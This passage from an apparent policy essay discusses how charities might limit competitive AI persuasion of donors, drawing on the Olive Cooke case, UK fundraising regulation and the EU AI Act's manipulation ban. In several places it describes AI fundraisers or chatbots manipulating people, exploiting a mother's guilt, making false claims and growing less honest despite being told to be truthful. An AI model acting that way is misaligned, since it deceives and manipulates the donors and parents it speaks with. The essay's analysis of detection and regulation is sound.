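The DEC also survived a breach. In 1968, during the Nigerian civil war, Oxfam broke ranks by running its own large publicity campaign for the breakaway state of Biafra, and took most of the public's donations. The other members criticised Oxfam sharply and pressed it to distance itself from the campaign for Biafra, but they did not dissolve the committee, so they followed the aggregative rule. The drawback, as the model predicts, was that Oxfam grew on the proceeds. Oxfam still valued its membership enough to want to keep it.

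### United Way and the pull of choice

The American United Way is the best-known attempt to replace separate appeals with one. It runs joint campaigns, many in workplaces, and shares the money among local charities. Rose-Ackerman found that competition makes charities spend too much on fundraising, which is a reason to have such a body.

Cordes and Rooney, whom Aldashev and colleagues quote, wrote in 2003 that donors' demands for more choice had revived the competition that joint campaigns were meant to reduce. Once a donor can direct her gift to the hospice, the hospice has a reason to court her, and she has a reason to notice how it differs from the food bank. In the model, donor choice raises *γ*.

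AI conversations would probably have the same effect, because they invite each donor to talk about what she cares about. This is hard to object to on the donor's behalf, since she may give more thoughtfully when she chooses for herself. An alliance that survives only by keeping donors from telling its members apart serves the charities better than it serves her.

Two hospices in neighbouring towns are therefore better candidates for an agreement than a hospice and a food bank, as long as the hospices write to the same people. Donors see the hospices as nearly interchangeable, so each would lose more if the other began to compete.

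### What shared resources need

Donors' goodwill resembles a fishery or a pasture, in that anyone can use it and overuse can ruin it. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had managed shared natural resources for generations without selling them off or handing them to the state. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she listed eight conditions that the lasting arrangements shared. The hospice and the food bank meet some of these conditions.

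| Ostrom's condition | Charities that share donors |
|---|---|
| **Clear limits on who may use the resource** | Mostly missing, since any charity can write to the town's donors |
| **Rules that suit local conditions** | Possible, since two directors can write their own |
| **Users help to make the rules** | Easy for directors, but donors have no seat |
| **Monitors who answer to the users** | Missing for private conversations |
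| **Penalties that start small and grow** | Weak, since the main threat is to end the agreement |
| **Cheap ways to settle disputes** | Possible if both boards accept one arbiter |
| **Freedom from outside interference** | Depends on regulators and on competition law |
| **Local groups nested within larger ones** | Partly present, through national umbrella bodies |

The lack of any limit on who can approach donors is a serious gap. If the hospice and the food bank both hold back, a national charity with an AI fundraiser can write to the same ten thousand people next week and benefit from the patience they preserved. The DEC solved this problem by controlling which charities could join. In 1968 it turned away Help the Aged, which had become a large advertiser, partly to protect what its members already had. No group of local charities controls access to donors' phones as the broadcasters controlled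 access to television.

Monitoring is the other large gap. In many of the irrigation systems that Ostrom studied, farmers took water in turn. The next farmer in line, who had the most to lose from cheating, was waiting at the ditch and could easily see if the one before took too long. When an AI talks to a donor, the donor is the only outsider who sees the conversation, and she doesn't know what the charities have promised each other.

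Penalties that grow with each breach would also help, because a slip by the hospice's software does not deserve the same penalty as a year of secret fundraising. The food bank might ask for an explanation after the first breach and a public apology after the next, and begin using AI persuasion only after that. Mild first steps also reduce the damage from a false accusation.

Some charities already submit to checks. Aldashev and colleagues describe a Dutch scheme in which a charity could carry a well-known quality logo only if it filed yearly reports and spent less than 25% of its funds on fundraising. A charity that exceeded the limit lost the logo. By 2009, charities with the logo covered more than 90% of the Dutch donation market. But because the scheme measured costs, a charity could use AI to send more messages while spending less.

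Two directors in one town could still fill much of the gap themselves. Each could let a trustee of the other charity see its software contracts, bills and monthly message counts, without showing anyone donors' private conversations. If this cut the time needed to notice a breach from four years to one, the lowest *w* at which the agreement holds would fall from 0.92 to 0.72, and a director who expected to stay for only five years would have reason to keep her word.

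## Rules for AI persuasion and who could enforce them

Even if the hospice and the food bank reach an agreement, a national charity can still write to the same ten thousand donors. A rule that covers every charity might stop it, provided someone can detect breaches and make them cost more than they raise. By late 2026, regulators, fundraisers and AI companies had each written rules that applied to AI persuasion. Britain had also rewritten its fundraising rules once already, after a scandal about charity letters, and the results are a guide to what such rules can do.

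### Olive Cooke's post

Olive Cooke was a volunteer poppy seller for the Royal British Legion, a charity for veterans, and gave money to many other causes. After she died in May 2015, newspapers reported claims that charities had hounded her. Her family did not think the charities had caused her death, but said the number of appeals in her post had distressed her.

The government asked the Fundraising Standards Board, which ran the charities' own complaints scheme, to investigate. Its *FRSB Investigation into Charity Fundraising Practices instigated by Mrs Olive Cooke's case* (2016) found that 99 of the 1,442 charities that replied held Cooke's details. Those 99 sent her 119 letters in 2000 and about 466 in 2014. She had told a local newspaper that she received 267 in one month, so the board thought it had counted only about a sixth of the total.

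The average charity in that group wrote to her fewer than six times a year. Each could check its own records and see nothing excessive, but none could see what the others were sending. Charities also added to the letters she received by passing on her address. Of the 99, 70 had got it from another charity or a list seller, and 24 charities, including some of those 70, had passed it on. Most of the 24 said they had her permission, but nearly all of these meant only that she had not opted out.

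### Why the old system missed it

The board relied on complaints, and Cooke had made few. Only five of the 99 charities had a record of her asking to come off their lists. Stopping the letters took effort, because 56 of the charities left her to contact them if she wanted to opt out and 16 gave her no way to do so. After her death made the news, the board received 384 complaints in three weeks, 42% of them about how often charities wrote.

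Fundraisers had also written their own rules. The board applied a code from the Institute of Fundraising, their professional body. The code allowed "reasonable persuasion" and set out what charities "ought" to do. The board's members raised about 60% of Britain's voluntary income, so a large part of the sector had not joined the board.

Sir Stuart Etherington, who ran an umbrella body for charities, led a review of fundraising self-regulation for the government. The review found that the board had been "ineffective in regulating fundraising" and recommended taking the code away from the institute, according to *Fundraising self-regulation review recommends replacing FRSB and creating 'Fundraising Preference Service'* (Lake, 2015). *Trustees of charities must fulfil their responsibilities* (Public Administration and Constitutional Affairs Committee, 2016) reports that Members of Parliament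 blamed charity trustees for failing to supervise their staff and called the review's plan the "last chance" for self-regulation.

The review wanted a regulator that could name offenders, order them to stop and require approval of their future campaigns. Osborne Clarke's *Etherington report proposes new fundraising regulator* notes that the review did not propose fines, because these could hurt donors and the people charities help. A £10,000 fine on the hospice would take money that could pay for 400 hours of nursing at £25 an hour.

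### What the reforms achieved

The Fundraising Regulator took over in July 2016. It depends on a voluntary levy on charities that spend £100,000 or more a year on fundraising, according to the Charity Commission's *Regulators join forces to remind the public of their responsibilities when fundraising*. In July 2017 it opened the Fundraising Preference Service, which lets anyone block messages from a charity they name. The service had a busy start, according to UK Fundraising's *Fundraising Preference Service used by 2,617 people in its first month* (2017). But only 2,667 people used it in all of 2024/25, blocking 7,527 contacts, according to the Fundraising Regulator's *Annual report and accounts 2024/25*. Relatives and carers acting for someone else made 38% of the blocks.

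Most charities comply when the regulator can check each one and publish the names of those that don't. The regulator collected about 98% of its voluntary levy, and it marks non-payers in red in its public directory. Civil Society's *Charities failing to read marketing opt-out requests on the rise* reported that in late 2023 the regulator found 34 charities that had left a total of 48 requests to block marketing unopened. People make thousands of these requests each year, so 48 is a small number.

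Charities comply less well with a duty that the regulator checks only occasionally. Parliament requires charities with incomes above £1 million to describe their fundraising in their annual reports. Civil Society's *Most charities now fully comply with rules on fundraising reporting, regulator finds* (2026) reports that 56% of a sample of 202 levy-payers fully complied, up from 33% in 2022. None of the 202 reported breaching the voluntary scheme.

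Serious investigations are rare. In 2024–25 the regulator closed eight, in which it found 45 breaches, and had more than 7,000 charities on its register. It also settles many concerns informally, but a charity that quietly misled its donors would run little risk of a full investigation.

### What British charities may and may not do with AI

The Fundraising Regulator's code covers anyone who raises money for charitable purposes in the UK, registered or not, but it is not legally binding. According to *Using the code*, the regulator learns of breaches from complaints and its own monitoring, usually publishes what it finds, and can tell a charity to stop displaying the regulator's badge.

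Some of the rules would forbid the hospice's worst messages. Under the Fundraising Regulator's *Behaviour when fundraising*, charities must not mislead donors, including by leaving out information, and must have evidence for any claim that people are likely to take literally. The hospice could not say that £25 pays for a whole night of nursing, or use the true story of the family it turned away without mentioning the burst pipe. But a donor who reads that story has no reason to suspect that anything was left out, so nobody is likely to complain.

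The limits on pressure are vaguer. Charities must not be "unreasonably persistent" or put undue pressure on anyone. The institute removed the allowance for "reasonable persuasion" after the Cooke case, a later edition of the Fundraising Regulator's rules restored it, and the current rules have dropped it again. In 2025 the regulator chose loose terms to avoid needing a new rule for every new method, but this means a fundraiser can't look up whether a weekly friendly message from an AI is too much.

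Charities also must not encourage donors to drop one charity for another. This rule bars the hospice's AI from asking someone to cancel a gift to the food bank, but it still allows the hospice to compete by reaching the donor first.

The Fundraising Regulator published its first guidance on AI, *Guidance for using artificial intelligence in fundraising*, in 2025. Under the guidance, a charity is responsible for everything its AI writes, even if a contractor runs the system. A person must check AI-written material before the charity uses it. Nobody can read each chatbot message before it is sent, so the charity must have a way to monitor and audit its chatbots. The more likely donors are to be misled about the AI, the more open the charity must be.

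The guidance doesn't limit how persuasive an AI may be, and it lets each charity decide whether to use one. The code also covers only fundraising, so it doesn't apply to an AI that collects petition signatures or persuades parents to accept a vaccine, as long as the AI doesn't ask for money.

### Rules that fundraisers and AI companies write

Fundraising.AI, a volunteer network of more than 20,000 people, offers a framework with ten headings, including privacy, accountability and legal compliance. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Getting AI Right* (2025), one of its founders advises charities to choose software that does not rely on "intrusive or manipulative tactics". The framework is voluntary, and the article mentions no checks or penalties. The US-based Association of Fundraising Professionals has a code of ethics that requires accurate appeals. The association can expel a fundraiser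 who breaks the code, but it has no power over the charity that employs her.

AI companies have more power because they can cut off customers. In October 2025 OpenAI's usage policies banned impersonation, political campaigning and lobbying. Anthropic banned campaign and lobbying material in general until September 2025, when it narrowed the ban to deceptive uses and the targeting of voters. A group that used AI to get people to write to their legislators might therefore have broken OpenAI's terms but not Anthropic's. The hospice may never read either company's terms, because it buys its AI from a fundraising company that pays for the underlying model.

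### The European ban on manipulation

The EU's AI Act is legally binding and carries heavy fines. Since 2 February 2025 it has banned AI that uses subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques. Under Article 5, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the ban applies only if the technique seriously impairs someone's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The Act also bans AI that exploits people's weaknesses due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, subject to the same harm requirement.

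A good purpose does not exempt anyone from the ban. The same article lets employers and schools use AI to infer people's emotions for medical or safety reasons. The drafters therefore wrote exceptions for good purposes where they wanted them, but they wrote none for manipulation. DLA Piper (2025) notes that under the European Commission's guidelines the ban can apply even if no person meant to deceive. So a health agency could not excuse its chatbot's manipulation by saying it had only told the chatbot to raise vaccination rates.

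The agency's good purpose does not protect it from the ban, but a good result might. The probing chatbot, for example, finds a mother's guilt and uses it to get her daughter vaccinated. If the vaccine is safe, her decision harms nobody, and the ban probably does not apply unless the conversation itself did her serious psychological harm. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* counts financial and psychological harm, and says authorities should consider cumulative effects and how vulnerable the person was. A widow's single gift of £20 would hardly qualify, but a year of gifts she could not afford might. The ban depends on what manipulation leads to, whereas most of the philosophers objected to how it works.

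The guidelines also protect "lawful persuasion", in which an AI may appeal to reason and emotion if it explains its objectives and how it works. The selective vaccine chatbot would therefore be on safer legal ground if it announced its aim. The European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act* also advise authorities to read the bans narrowly, because violations carry the highest fines in the Act. Each country decides whether to fine its own public bodies, so a health agency may face no fine.

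### Telling people that it is an AI

The EU AI Act's disclosure duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. Suppliers must design AI systems to tell people when they are dealing with AI (European Commission, *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers*, 2026). The notice must be clear and come no later than the first interaction (Stephenson Harwood, *EU AI Act update*).

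The organisation using the AI must label deepfakes, as well as AI-generated content on matters of public interest that has had no human review or editorial control. A campaign whose staff review each leaflet therefore need not label the text. Suppliers must also add hidden marks that let software detect AI-generated content. Systems on sale before August 2026 had until 2 December to comply.

The notice must tell people that they are talking to an AI, but it need not disclose the AI's aim or instructions. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, persuasion clearly weakened only when the aim or instructions were disclosed, so the Act requires the disclosure that least reduces a persuader's influence once a conversation has begun.

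The largest fines in the table below come from the Commission's guidelines and from Komsitsky (2026).

| | Who must comply | How a breach comes to light | Heaviest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| **UK fundraising code** | Anyone raising money for charitable purposes in the UK | Complaints, and monitoring by the regulator | A published finding and loss of the badge |
| **AI companies' terms** | Their customers | The company's own records | Loss of the service |
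| **EU ban on manipulation** | Suppliers and professional users of AI in the EU | Complaints, and investigations by national authorities | €35 million, or for companies 7% of worldwide turnover if that is higher |
| **EU disclosure duties** | Suppliers, and users of AI for some kinds of content | The same | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover |

The EU's rules don't cover the British hospice writing to British donors. They may still affect it if its supplier also sells in the EU and prefers to build one product for both markets.

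### Conversations that nobody else sees

The letters Olive Cooke received were on paper, and her family could give investigators evidence of them. But a conversation with an AI exists only on the donor's phone and in the records of whoever runs the system.

Complaints are a poor way to find false claims in private conversations, because people usually don't notice that the claims are false. Suppose 2% of the hospice's 580 conversations contain a false claim, which misleads about 12 donors. If one misled donor in a thousand finds out and complains, the regulator has about a 1% chance of hearing from any of the 12. At the same rates, a national charity with 500,000 conversations would mislead 10,000 people and produce about ten complaints.

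Checking conversations at random works far better. The chance of finding at least one false claim in 150 conversations is about

1 − 0.98¹⁵⁰ ≈ 95%.

A sample of 150 conversations would be enough to check either a small charity or a huge one, but someone has to choose them from the complete record. A charity that picked its own would be tempted to leave out the awkward ones, and an auditor it hired and could replace might not object.

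### Making breaches visible

A public archive could hold the instructions that each organisation gives its AI. Most donors would never look at it, but journalists and opposing campaigns would. They could then answer arguments that they would otherwise never see. The archive could not include full transcripts, because donors tell these systems about their illnesses and bereavements.

An archive of instructions would need to be paired with audits of real conversations, since El and Zou's models became less honest despite an instruction to be truthful. The archive would also let every campaign see which instructions its rivals had found worth using, which might spread the most effective ones.

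Donors can detect a breach of an opt-out register themselves, because they only have to notice an unwanted message, without judging whether it is true. But they also have to do the work of opting out. When the Fundraising Preference Service opened, each contact with it could block up to three charities. Olive Cooke would have needed 33 contacts to block the 99 charities in the board's sample, and charities outside the sample would have kept writing. The service has since raised the limit per online request, but people still have to name each charity. A single request to stop AI conversations from every charity would suit someone like Cooke better, though it would also block the few she might have welcomed.

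Forethought's *Project ideas* (2024) proposes giving people AI tools that point out dishonest tactics in a conversation as they happen. It also suggests training AI to recognise arguments that persuade just as well whether or not their conclusion is true. A donor could use such a tool without help from the charity or a regulator. But the essay warns that people might ask their assistants to shield them from views they dislike, including correct ones.

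### The companies in the middle

The firms that run the AI are best placed to enforce a limit, because they hold the records and can change the software. A fundraising company with 200 client charities could build a rule against using a donor's bereavement into its product, and the rule would apply to all 200 the same day. If data-protection law and the charities allowed it to compare their donor lists, the company could in principle also notice when five of them were writing to the same woman and cap the total, which no charity could do for Olive Cooke.

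The company has little reason to do so, since it earns money when charities use its AI and gains if the hospice and the food bank both sign up. British rules put little pressure on it. In September 2026 the Fundraising Regulator's policy director wrote that firms advising charities on AI may fall outside the regulator's control, so it only "strongly encouraged" them to reflect its guidance (Winyard, in *Support and advice for fundraisers should reflect our AI guidance*). UK Fundraising's *Regulator tells AI advisers and suppliers to reflect its guidance too* noted that the regulator had set out no formal way to make them comply. A company whose AI asks people for donations could still count as a third-party fundraiser, which the regulator's code covers.

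The EU puts more of the duty on suppliers. The Commission expects them to build in reasonable safeguards, rule out banned uses in their contracts and act if they learn that a customer is misusing the system. It also warns them against general monitoring of their customers. That protects the privacy of charities and donors, but it means the firms with the records are not supposed to look through all of them.

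If suppliers did enforce broad limits, a few companies would decide what causes may say. An accuracy rule would have them judge disputes such as the one over vapes. A charity that campaigns for stricter laws on AI would depend on the goodwill of the firms it wants to restrain. Anthropic's change of terms in 2025 may have been sensible, but no campaigner or voter had a say in it.

The danger is smaller if suppliers enforce rules that others have written in public, and if those rules don't require suppliers to judge who is right. A supplier can easily cap the number of messages, make the AI disclose that it is an AI, or send random transcripts to an auditor. People who have to give reasons and can hear appeals are better suited to judge whether a claim about nicotine is fair.

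No supplier can enforce anything on an organisation that downloads a free model and runs it on its own computers. The EU's bans and disclosure duties still apply to systems built on such models, but the authorities would have to find the organisation first, without a supplier's records.

### The case against strict rules

Small and micro charities make up 82% of the sector in Britain and have small fundraising teams and low budgets, according to Herrero and Concannon's *Toward a Framework for Responsible AI in Storytelling for Nonprofit Fundraising*. AI could give them something that only large charities could afford before, and a costly rule would take it away. If an auditor spends 20 minutes on each of 150 conversations at £40 an hour, the audit costs £2,000 whatever the charity's size. That is about £3.45 for each of the hospice's 580 conversations, but less than half a penny for each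 of the national charity's 500,000.

Strict rules also have the most effect on organisations that obey them. A code of practice would not have stopped whoever sent 90,000 fake responses to the vape consultation. The British fundraising code covers a health charity's appeals for money but not a tobacco company's persuasion, so tightening it would restrain only one side of that dispute. If honest charities sent fewer messages, donors might also respond more often to dishonest charities.

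These objections are strong against expensive rules and bans on AI conversations, but weaker against a rule requiring an AI to identify itself and stay truthful. In the experiments, persuaders with good facts lost some clicks and donations under these two requirements but little else, so a small charity with a good case could keep most of the benefit.

Regulators could also match the expensive duties to the size of the charity's operation. The levy already starts at £100,000 of fundraising spending, and random audits could start at a set number of conversations a year. That would exempt the hospice, which might mislead 12 people, and cover the national charity, which might mislead 10,000. Small charities that use the same software could share one audit of it, with 200 of them paying £10 each for the £2,000 check. But a shared audit would not show whether the hospice's AI gave the right price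 for an hour's nursing.
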